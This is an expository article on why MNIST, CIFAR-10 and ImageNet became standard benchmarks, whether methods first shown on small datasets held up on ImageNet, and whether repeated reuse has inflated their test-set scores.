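Fergus remembered CIFAR-10 becoming a good introductory dataset as interest in deep learning spread, because "every student can run CIFAR-10 on their laptop". In the survey by Souza and colleagues, 193 of the 295 respondents (65%) had first encountered CIFAR-10 during their studies, and most of those in academia routinely used it in their teaching. Personal connections mattered too, at least at the start. Bengio knew about the dataset before its release because Hinton had been talking about it, and his students soon began using it.

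Software libraries make familiar datasets even easier to use. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) attributes MNIST's popularity to its small size and to its support in libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which provide ready-made code for building neural networks. These libraries include a function that fetches the MNIST images and converts them to a network's input format. ImageNet also has a large body of supporting software. Moritz Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that this software made it steadily simpler and faster to develop models on ImageNet.

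Teaching and software libraries probably sustained the popularity of these datasets more than they created it. MNIST, for example, had existed for nearly two decades when TensorFlow came out in 2015. Teachers and library developers have good reason to pick a dataset that people already know, so early popularity leads to more exposure later.

### Reviewers and comparable numbers

Researchers also have to get their papers past reviewers. Dehghani and colleagues write that criticism of the choice of benchmark is something "any ML researcher will face eventually". A reviewer might object that a paper leaves out a particular dataset, or that its method doesn't have the best score on it. They argue that authors come to prefer safe choices over time, and that reviewers may ask for results on an established dataset even when it doesn't suit the method.

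This is mostly an argument from experience, but they did look at papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and every one reported results on GLUE, a collection of language tests. That shows how strong such a norm can become, but not that reviewers caused it, since researchers may have wanted the comparison themselves.

Actual reviews suggest that authors face more than one kind of pressure. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 74,000 reviews from a leading deep learning conference in 2024 and 2025. The weaknesses it catalogues include using too few datasets and using only synthetic or toy datasets. The first complaint encourages authors to add another familiar benchmark, but the second makes it risky to rely on MNIST alone. An author can satisfy both by reporting MNIST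 or CIFAR-10 alongside something larger.

The expectation seems to have lasted. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reports that researchers have to show results on dominant benchmarks even when a more specialised one would be technically more appropriate. *Position* (2026), which argues for valuing papers for their ideas, criticises the field for still often judging work by benchmark numbers.

The best numerical support for this explanation is the importance that survey respondents attached to comparability. But researchers can want comparable results for reasons other than satisfying reviewers. Published scores help them judge their own methods, and a dataset that thousands of people have used has more scores to compare against.

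### Citations of papers that use CIFAR-10

Souza and colleagues also used citations to estimate how much CIFAR-10 had contributed to deep learning. They took 28,393 journal and conference papers from 2010 to 2022 and modelled the number of citations each could expect from patents and from other scientific papers. The fuller version of their model has this form:

$$E[\text{citations}] = \exp(\beta_1 C_{\text{only}} + \beta_2 C_{\text{others}} + \beta_3 I + \text{controls})$$

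Here $C_{\text{only}}$ is 1 if a paper names only CIFAR-10, $C_{\text{others}}$ is 1 if it names CIFAR-10 along with other datasets, and $I$ is 1 if it names ImageNet. Each is otherwise 0. The controls include the numbers of authors and references, the share of authors from companies, the subject area and the year. The exponential turns each coefficient into a multiplier. For patents in 2010–2014, for instance, $\beta_1$ was 1.090, and $e^{1.090}$ is about 2.97, so papers naming only CIFAR-10 received 197% more citations than similar papers naming neither dataset.

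| Difference in citations for papers naming | Patents, 2010–2014 | Patents, 2015–2022 | Science, 2010–2014 | Science, 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | +197% | +47%* | +102% | +9%* |
| CIFAR-10 and others | +157%* | +1%* | +295% | −19%* |
| ImageNet | +161% | +7%* | +81% | +47% |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

In the early years, papers using CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally received many more citations than papers using neither. After 2014, the only clear advantage is ImageNet's in scientific citations. Souza and colleagues take the 47% figure for patents as a sign that CIFAR-10 remains useful in industry, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they counted every paper that names CIFAR-10, rather than separating those that name only CIFAR-10, its advantage in patents over the full period was no longer significant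 either.

These correlations can't show why researchers chose CIFAR-10, because they measure what happened to papers after the choice. They also can't show that using it earned a paper more citations, because the controls don't measure the authors' reputation or the quality of their ideas. Bengio's group, for example, heard about the dataset early from Hinton, and papers from such prominent groups might have attracted attention whatever data they used. And because the model treats CIFAR-10 as a single yes-or-no variable, it can't separate the effect of the dataset's size from that of its format, labels or fame.

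Souza and colleagues describe the study as primarily descriptive and acknowledge that they couldn't see which datasets people used before publication. This is a serious gap because the interviewees valued CIFAR-10 largely for trying out ideas at that stage. The analysis also leaves out 23 papers with exceptionally high citation counts, including the one that introduced ResNet, a very influential network design. This makes the estimates more stable but removes some of the breakthroughs that CIFAR-10 may have helped produce.

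### Fashion-MNIST, merit and lock-in

A dataset can stay in use because it is good or because of lock-in, where people keep using it because others do, even though an alternative would serve them better. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares machine learning benchmarks with IQ tests, discusses lock-in as a form of path dependence, in which early choices make similar later ones more likely. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), a critical study of benchmark datasets, compares them to the model organisms of laboratory science. Biologists study fruit flies partly because so many others already have, and MNIST also benefits from having been widely studied.

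Fashion-MNIST is close to an experiment on lock-in. In 2017, Xiao and colleagues at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, set out to replace MNIST with a dataset that was harder but equally convenient. They took front-view photographs of 70,000 products, shrank them to 28 × 28 pixels, converted them to greyscale and inverted the brightness. The ten classes are types of product, such as coats, sneakers and bags. The training and test sets have the same sizes and file format as MNIST's, so users can switch by changing only the web address from which their program fetches the data.

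Fashion-MNIST is clearly harder than MNIST. A support vector machine, a standard method, classified 97.3% of MNIST's test digits correctly but only 89.7% of the clothing images. Xiao and colleagues contrast their dataset with EMNIST, which adds letters to MNIST. EMNIST has more classes, so anyone switching to it has to change the network as well as the data-loading code.

Fashion-MNIST found plenty of users but didn't replace MNIST. If researchers chose purely on convenience and difficulty, it should have overtaken MNIST quickly. The Papers With Code archive has less than half as many papers for Fashion-MNIST as for MNIST, though that comparison favors MNIST, which came out 23 years earlier. In the survey of model-stealing research, the two were almost level.

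It most obviously lacked MNIST's familiarity and long history of published results, so this case is stronger evidence for lock-in than any of the others. But someone who only wants to check that a new program works may prefer MNIST because it is easier, and a poor score on it almost certainly means a mistake in the code.

Established datasets can lose their place, as Caltech-101 did, and new ones can gain one. COCO, released in 2014, became one of the four most-named datasets within a few years. Each scene has several labelled objects, so it suited tasks that CIFAR-10 couldn't support. Researchers seem willing to move when a new dataset lets them do something new. They are much slower to give up an old dataset for a harder version of the same task, such as CIFAR-100 or Fashion-MNIST.

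Lock-in is also hard to separate entirely from merit, because part of a benchmark's value comes from the number of people using it. A better dataset with no published results is less useful to the first person who tries it than it would be if everyone switched together. Keeping the same benchmark mainly disadvantages unfamiliar methods. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a completely new approach has to compete with ones that researchers have spent years tuning to that benchmark.

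How much this matters depends on whether the old datasets still identified the better methods. Hardt argues in his essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that they largely did, because popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. If he is right, researchers lost less by staying with CIFAR-10 than its small size and ten classes would suggest.

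## What was reported on them, and whether small-dataset results hold on ImageNet

The best error rates on all four datasets have fallen at least fourfold since researchers began competing on them. The table compares an early leading result with a later one.

| Dataset and measure | Early error | Later error | Errors left per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7% (1998) | 0.13% (2021) | 13 |
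| CIFAR-10 | 9.4% (2013) | 0.3% (2020) | 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.6% (2013) | 3.9% (2020) | about 390 |
| ImageNet-1k, top-5 | 28.2% (2010) | 3.57% (2015) | 357 |
| ImageNet-1k, top-1 | 38.1% (2012) | 9.0% (2022) | 900 |

Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. A Microsoft team won in 2015 with 3.57%. AlexNet's better-known figure of 15.3% comes from a version that also trained on ImageNet images outside the contest set. The top-1 figure for 2022 is the 91.0% accuracy of CoCa, a Google model. The CIFAR figures come from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2013 work on maxout networks and Foret and colleagues' 2020 work on sharpness-aware minimization, a training method.

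The later CIFAR results and the 2022 ImageNet result came from networks first trained on hundreds of millions, or even billions, of other images. The 2013 networks trained only on the CIFAR images. Part of the improvement therefore comes from extra data and doesn't show that methods got better at learning from CIFAR's 50,000 training images.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the ceiling that researchers can learn little from the remaining differences about which method is better. MNIST reached that state around 2012. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021), a survey for physicists who build computing devices, lists a software result on MNIST for most years up to 2020. The 2012 result has an accuracy of 99.77%, and four of the eight later results are lower.

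An accuracy of 99.77% on MNIST means 23 errors on the test set, and the later record of 99.87% means 13. The 95% margin is about 9 errors either way for the first and 7 for the second, so the ranges overlap. Scoring both models on the same images allows a somewhat finer comparison, but a difference of ten errors is still very little to base it on. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe MNIST as essentially "solved".

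CIFAR-10 is in much the same position, with about 30 errors left. CIFAR-100 has more room for improvement. Chance matters less on ImageNet, where a top-5 error of 3.57% on 100,000 test images has a margin of only about 0.1 points. The labels are a more likely limit, because some are wrong and others name only one of several objects in the picture.

Researchers can still use a saturated dataset to measure something other than accuracy. In CIFAR-10 "speedrunning", people compete to train a network to 94% accuracy in the shortest time. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) reports cutting one such run from 1.359 to 1.348 seconds on a single AI processor, an H100.

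### Methods that became standard

Several methods that are now standard became known through results on these datasets. One is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that its units can't rely too heavily on each other. When Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012, it reduced one network's error on CIFAR-10 from 16.6% to 15.6%. The gain was larger on ImageNet, the harder dataset, where dropout reduced another network's top-1 error from 48.6% to 42.4%.

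Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network so that they keep a similar average and spread throughout training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) first illustrated it on MNIST, then showed that adding it to a leading ImageNet network let the network reach its usual accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

Residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft had noticed that adding layers to an ordinary network eventually made it worse, even on its own training images. A 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10, and a 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one on ImageNet. They added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, so that those layers only have to learn a correction to it. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 28.5% to 25.0%. Both the problem and the benefit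 of shortcuts appeared on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet.

### Where the small datasets are still in use

Research on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, still routinely uses CIFAR-10. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) tests its theory on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and *Muon with Nesterov Momentum* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 alongside a small language model. Researchers seeking alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks also work mostly at this scale. *PotentialEP* (2026) applies one such alternative to image generators and calls them "CIFAR-scale" in its title. These examples show that the practice continues, but not how common it is.

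Both fields use the small datasets because comparing optimizers properly takes many training runs and the alternative training methods are often slow to simulate. Whether these datasets are good enough depends on how often a result on MNIST or CIFAR-10 also holds on ImageNet.

### Learning rules modelled on the brain

Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends a network's error backwards through its layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. The backward path uses the same weights (connection strengths) as the forward path. This is hard to reconcile with the brain, where connections run in one direction and there is no obvious mechanism to keep the weights of two separate paths equal.

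Researchers have proposed several rules that avoid the problem. In feedback alignment, the error travels back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually adapt to them. In target propagation, each layer receives a target for its activity, computed from the layer above. Early results on MNIST and CIFAR were encouraging.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, then tried these rules on ImageNet. On MNIST, target propagation did slightly worse than backpropagation. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, though one version roughly matched backpropagation in a simple network. Feedback alignment did well on both datasets and struggled with only one type of network on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, every method except backpropagation did very badly. Random guessing would give a top-1 error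 of 99.9%, while feedback alignment had an error of 93.08% and the versions of target propagation had errors between 98.34% and 99.36%.

Backpropagation also did poorly in the same network, with an error of 71.43%. To stay closer to biology, Bartunov and colleagues used networks that don't share filters across the image. Such networks need far more memory, so theirs had to be small. This made it unclear whether the learning rules or the networks caused the high error.

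*Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with ordinary convolutional networks and added a rule called sign-symmetry, in which the backward weights copy only the signs of the forward weights, not their sizes.

| Rule | Backward weights | Top-1 error, ResNet-18 | Top-1 error, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | same as forward | 33.14% | 49.15% |
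| Sign-symmetry | signs of forward weights | 37.91% | 47.57% |
| Feedback alignment | random and fixed | 90.52% | 93.45% |

The learning rule mattered much more than the network. Sign-symmetry came close to backpropagation in one network and slightly beat it in the other, while feedback alignment failed in both. Using backpropagation for the last layer alone improved feedback alignment on ResNet-18, but only to 73.01%. Yet according to Xiao and colleagues, earlier work had found both rules comparable to backpropagation on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR. Those results gave almost no indication that the two rules would differ by more than 50 points on ImageNet with ResNet-18.

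Other alternatives to backpropagation took longer to reach ImageNet. Predictive coding networks, a model from neuroscience, learn by letting the activity in all their layers settle into agreement. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reported results on datasets up to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 training images. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on full ImageNet. Their method pushes the network's output slightly towards or away from the right answer, lets the other layers settle again, and adjusts the weights according to the change. The network had a top-5 error of 13.23%, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation.

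Kerjan and colleagues also compared two cost functions, which are formulas for how bad a network's answer is, and found that the one that did better on every small dataset did worse on a larger one. Squared error measures the distance between the output and the right answer, while cross-entropy penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Squared error gave a lower top-1 error on MNIST (0.32% against 0.45%), CIFAR-10 (7.8% against 9.7%) and CIFAR-100 (30.1% against 34.7%). On ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, cross-entropy gave a much lower error (60.0% against 70.8%). The same reversal occurred with backpropagation, so the new learning method didn't cause it.

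Image size and network design can't explain the reversal either, because the ImageNet pictures were shrunk to CIFAR's size and the networks had the same five-layer design. That leaves the number of classes, the number of images or the settings. The settings were at least partly responsible, since squared error did much better once Kerjan and colleagues gave the output layer smaller starting weights. Choosing both the cost function and the starting weights on CIFAR-100 would therefore have led to unexpectedly poor results on ImageNet.

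### Training on fewer images

Data pruning means removing the less useful training images before training, ideally without any loss of accuracy. It requires a score for how useful each image is. One such score, EL2N, comes from training about ten networks for a short time and measuring how wrong they still are on each image:

$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert p_k(x) - y \rVert_2$$

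Here $p_k(x)$ is the list of probabilities that network $k$ gives to the classes, $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $K$ is the number of networks. A high score means a hard image. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues report in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that earlier researchers had trained on only the hardest half of CIFAR-10, or the hardest three-quarters of CIFAR-100, without losing accuracy.

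Sorscher and colleagues then compared eight existing scores on ImageNet. Most did better than removing images at random, but only a few matched training on the full dataset, and those needed about 80% of the images. The scores also tended to remove more images from some classes than from others, which hurt accuracy until they corrected for it. The best existing score needed a lot of computing. They developed one that needed less, based on how typical an image is of a group of similar images, and it performed about as well.

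They suggest that ImageNet may be harder to prune because its makers had already filtered out uninformative pictures. The number of images per class might also matter, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class and tolerates the most pruning. But ImageNet-1k has more than twice as many per class as CIFAR-100 and seems to tolerate slightly less pruning, so the number of images per class can't be the whole explanation.

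The broader idea did carry over. Sorscher and colleagues had predicted from theory that, with enough initial data, keeping the hard images would make the error fall faster as the dataset grew than keeping random ones, and they found this on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the number of images people could safely discard didn't transfer, and most of the practical value of pruning depends on that number.

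### Lottery tickets

Related research removes weights from the network instead of images from the data. The lottery ticket hypothesis (Frankle and Carbin, 2019) holds that an untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn just as well by itself. Researchers look for this smaller network by training the full one, deleting the smallest weights, resetting the rest to their initial values, and repeating. If the small network then trains to the original accuracy, it is called a "winning ticket".

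*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) shows that the procedure works on MNIST but fails on a deeper residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary settings. On MNIST, a small network that kept 10.7% of its weights reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the full network. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached 90.5%, but the supposed ticket, with 16.7% of the weights, reached only 87.7%, and a network with the same number of weights chosen at random did equally well. Changing the training schedule made the procedure work on CIFAR-10, but Frankle and colleagues call such changes brittle and say they had no principled justification.

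The original procedure failed on ImageNet too, but resetting the remaining weights to their values after a short period of training worked. Three ImageNet networks could be made 50% to 70% smaller without losing accuracy when the weights were reset to a point between 3.5% and 6.6% of the way through training. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) notes that researchers usually call this version Lottery Ticket Rewinding.

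The change weakens the claim. The original hypothesis was about untrained networks, and it raised the hope of shrinking them before training. The ImageNet result only shows that small networks exist once training has begun. The failure also occurred with a deeper network on CIFAR-10, so it isn't specific to ImageNet.

### Architectures found on CIFAR-10

A search program can design a network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. The program has to train thousands of candidates, which would have taken far too much computation on ImageNet. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph and colleagues at Google (2017) therefore used CIFAR-10 to search for a small block of layers. They then stacked more copies of the best block to build a larger network and trained it from scratch on ImageNet. The network reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, 1.2 points above the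 best human-designed architecture at the time.

They had planned for the move to ImageNet by designing a block that can be used at any image size and in a network of any depth. The result also shows only that a block that did very well on CIFAR-10 made a good ImageNet network. Another block might have been better on ImageNet, but the search would have missed it if it did poorly on CIFAR-10.

### Muon

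A more recent success is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others developed through CIFAR-10 speedrunning. According to PyPI's *Muon optimizer* page, it lowered the record for reaching 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100, an older AI processor. The Chinese company behind the Kimi language models later used it for large-scale training, and PyTorch now includes it.

An ordinary optimizer such as SGD (stochastic gradient descent) changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For one layer, the proposed changes form a matrix $G$, which can be factored as

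$$G = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The numbers in $\Sigma$ give the strength of the change in each independent direction. A few are often much larger than the others and dominate the step. Muon omits $\Sigma$ and updates the weights by $-\eta\, U V^{\top}$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, so every direction gets equal strength. Factoring the matrix exactly at each step would be slow, so Muon uses a quick approximation.

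*Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with SGD on both datasets.

| Training | Muon accuracy | SGD accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | 87.18% | 84.99% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 epochs | 94.02% | 91.25% | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, 1 epoch | 54.05% | 30.47% | 23.6 |
| ImageNet, 30 epochs | 74.82% | 70.25% | 4.6 |

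Muon's advantage held on ImageNet and was larger there, but it shrank a great deal with longer training. Boissin and colleagues say that SGD remains highly competitive in very long runs, such as 600 epochs. They describe the gap as narrowing on CIFAR-10 too, but their figures show it growing slightly. Muon's 30-epoch ImageNet runs also took about a fifth longer on average, although the timings varied a lot. The finding that Muon learns faster therefore carried over to ImageNet, but this doesn't show that it produces a better network in the end.

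In the same experiments, a negative result on CIFAR-10 also held on ImageNet. Muon treats the filters of a convolutional network as a flat matrix, which isn't quite correct mathematically. Boissin and colleagues built a version that handles the filters properly, but it did no better on either dataset, scoring 93.98% on CIFAR-10 and 74.53% on ImageNet.

CIFAR-10 can also make a method look less useful than it is. *Beyond Muon* (2026) introduces a relative of Muon that needs less compute but was merely competitive in CIFAR-10 speedruns. Its main advantage appeared in large transformers, the type of network behind language models, so a researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 might have dropped it.

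### Experimental hardware

Even MNIST can be difficult for people who build new kinds of computing devices. Many of these devices use resistive memory, which stores a network's weights as electrical resistances, so that currents passing through it carry out the multiplications. Their builders hope this will save time and energy.

Tye and colleagues list fifteen such systems from 2014 to 2020, with a median accuracy on MNIST of about 92%. Ten of them did worse than the nearest-neighbour program of 1998, which reached 95%, and four did worse than that year's linear classifier, which reached 88%. None matched LeNet-4, a small convolutional network from the same year, which reached 98.9%. Accuracy didn't clearly improve over time, with results of 98.5% in 2014 and 77% in 2020.

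Tye and colleagues complain that papers on devices often call 90% comparable to a simulated 94%. On MNIST that is a huge difference, since the best and tenth-best software results were only 0.09 points apart. But they also think accuracy alone is an unfair measure. The best program at the time had about 1.5 million adjustable parameters, while many of the devices had hundreds or thousands. They propose counting the energy used as well:

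$$\text{joules per recognition} = \frac{\text{power} \times \text{time}}{\text{recognition rate}}$$

A device with 90% accuracy could score higher on this measure if it used much less energy. That would be a good reason to keep developing it, but it wouldn't show that the device could handle ImageNet. An MNIST score of 90% mainly shows that the circuit works and can hold a trained network. A linear classifier gets 88%, so the score is little evidence that the device can do what makes deep networks useful.

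### What separates the results that scaled

Most of the results that failed to hold on ImageNet were claims that something could be removed without hurting performance. Feedback alignment removed matched backward weights, data pruning removed half the images, and lottery tickets removed most of the network. An easy dataset makes such claims look better than they are, because a method can lose much of its ability to learn before the score drops. Dropout, residual networks, the searched architectures and Muon instead had to improve on strong existing methods, and having more capacity than the dataset requires doesn't help much with that.

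There are exceptions in both directions. Sign-symmetry was also reported to cause little or no loss, and that mostly held up. Squared error clearly improved results on all three small datasets but made them worse on the shrunken ImageNet. The pattern is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of claims of little or no loss, but it can't replace a test on harder data.

Depth also mattered. The lottery ticket procedure failed on CIFAR-10 when the network was deeper, so a researcher could have found the problem without training on ImageNet. Testing on the 32-pixel version of ImageNet takes fairly little compute too, and it was enough to reveal the problem with squared error. *Muon-C* (2026), which adapts Muon to the filters of convolutional networks, also used this version to confirm an advantage first seen on CIFAR-10, although the task there was generating images.

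These cases can't show how often CIFAR-10 results hold on ImageNet. Dropout and Muon are well known because they worked on larger problems. A method that improved CIFAR-10 scores but didn't help on ImageNet would probably never have become famous enough to be listed.

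## Whether years of reuse have worn out the test sets

Every score in those comparisons came from a test set that other researchers had already used many times. A test score is trustworthy if nobody looked at results on the test images before choosing the model, because luck is then as likely to hurt the score as to help it. That changes once researchers choose methods by their test scores. If a researcher tries ten versions of a network and publishes the one with the lowest test error, that version is probably good, but it probably also happens to suit those particular images. The next researcher starts from the published version and repeats the process.

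When reusing a test set makes scores too high, researchers call it adaptive overfitting. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, takes the strict view that once information from a test set has reached the person designing the model, that set can never be a true test set again. The book advises people who run a series of benchmark contests to keep several test sets and demote each one to a validation set after use, but none of the four datasets works this way.

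### How bad it could be in theory

Suppose researchers fix $k$ models before anyone looks at the test results. Let $\hat{R}(f_i)$ be the error of model $i$ on $n$ test images and $R(f_i)$ its true error on unlimited images from the same source. Then, with probability at least $1-d$, every one of the $k$ models satisfies

$$|\hat{R}(f_i) - R(f_i)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/d)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test images and $d = 0.05$, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly because the formula uses only the logarithm of the number of models.

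The guarantee fails if people choose later models based on earlier results. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that a simple strategy can then cause an error in a score on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of models and $n$ is the number of test images. For 1,000 models and 10,000 images, that is about 32 percentage points.

The strategy resembles the common practice of combining the best of many models. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on a task with two classes. Each gets about half of the 10,000 test images right, but by luck some score 50.4% and others 49.6%. Someone then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and lets all 1,000 vote on each image. Each program now has a tiny advantage on these images, and voting adds the advantages together. The combined program gets about 60% of the test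 images right but still only 50% of new ones. The error is 10 points rather than the 32 given by $\sqrt{k/n}$, because the formula leaves out a constant factor, but the error would keep growing with more programs.

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that in the worst case a test set could become essentially useless once the number of models exceeds the number of test images. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10,000 test images each, and researchers have certainly trained more models than that on them. In theory, then, the effect of reuse could range from a negligible error to a worthless test set, and the only way to measure it is to score the models on new images.

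### New digits for MNIST

MNIST offers the cleanest check, because 50,000 digits from its original test set went missing before anyone could tune models on them. Yadav and Bottou included the recovered digits in the QMNIST dataset and used them to test models trained on the standard MNIST training set.

| Model | Error on the official 10,000 digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
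| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every error rate rose, but by less than half a percentage point. The ranking stayed the same except that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places, and the differences between them are too small to mean much. The official digits were also a good guide for choosing settings. For example, the number of neighbours that worked best on them also worked best on the recovered digits.

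Reuse probably doesn't fully explain the rise in error. A nearest-neighbour classifier has almost nothing to tune, yet its error rose by 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5's. The recovered digits may be a little harder, since they come from a wider group of writers than the official ones.

### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Nobody had a spare set of test images for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). To make CIFAR-10.1, a new test set of 2,000 images, they went back to 80 Million Tiny Images, and two graduate students on the team followed the original labelling instructions. To make ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 images, they gathered Flickr photographs from about the same period as the originals and paid Mechanical Turk workers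 to check them.

A model's error can differ between the old and new test sets for three reasons, which Recht and colleagues write as a sum:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ is the error on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ is the error on the new one. $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors the model would have on unlimited images from the old and new sources. The first bracket measures adaptive overfitting, the second measures any distribution shift between the sources, and the third is random sampling error, which is at most about 1 percentage point with 10,000 images.

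| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| **ImageNet (top-1)** | | | | |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
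| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than chance would explain. But the models' ranking stayed nearly the same.

Recht and colleagues found that later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones. Adaptive overfitting should have had the opposite effect, because researchers developed the later models after more years of reuse. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Some of this would happen with any harder test, because the gap between two test sets has to shrink as a model approaches 100% on both. But a slope this steep is hard to explain if recent gains existed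 only on the old images. Random features and Fisher vectors, the leading approaches before convolutional networks, also lost 12.5 and 11.0 points.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They tested this on ImageNet using each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed its class. For ImageNetV2, they had tried to match the selection frequencies of the original images, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test images. When they instead took the ten most frequently selected candidates in each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. They had checked both new sets by hand for wrong labels, so choosing different correct images changed accuracy by about 14 points.

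These results don't rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would leave both the order and the slope unchanged.

### Why ImageNetV2 was harder

ImageNetV2 was much harder than the original test set, even though its selection frequencies were meant to match those of the original images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference to noise in the matching.

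Recht and colleagues had shown each image to only about ten workers, so the measured frequencies were rough estimates. Suppose eight out of ten workers select a photograph from Flickr search results. Many of those results fit the class poorly, so it may well be a mediocre example that a larger group would have selected less often. An ImageNet photograph with the same measured frequency is more likely to be a good example that a larger group would have selected more often, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered out poor examples. Matching these two photographs therefore makes the new test set harder.

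Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image and found averages of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the earlier measurement, ImageNetV2 had been slightly ahead, at 73% compared with 71%. They estimated that if the true frequencies had matched, the models' accuracy would have dropped by an average of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, instead of 11.7. This estimate depends on a statistical model of the workers' answers, but a different correction gave a similar drop of 4.6 points.

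The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting, other differences between the images, or both, so adaptive overfitting on ImageNet probably amounts to a few points at most. The correction also weakens one argument against adaptive overfitting. It lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09), so better models no longer clearly gain more on the new images than on the old ones. But their gains on the old images do seem to carry over to the new ones, which matters more for judging whether progress was real.

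### Evidence from Kaggle contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, lets researchers study test set reuse without collecting new data. It normally divides each contest's test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants can see their public score throughout the contest and adapt to it, but learn their private score only at the end. If entrants consistently score better on the public part, that is a sign of adaptive overfitting.

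Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average public and private scores were within 2 points of each other, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps. One hadn't divided its data randomly, and the other four had very little test data, such as 90 examples or recordings from only seven people.

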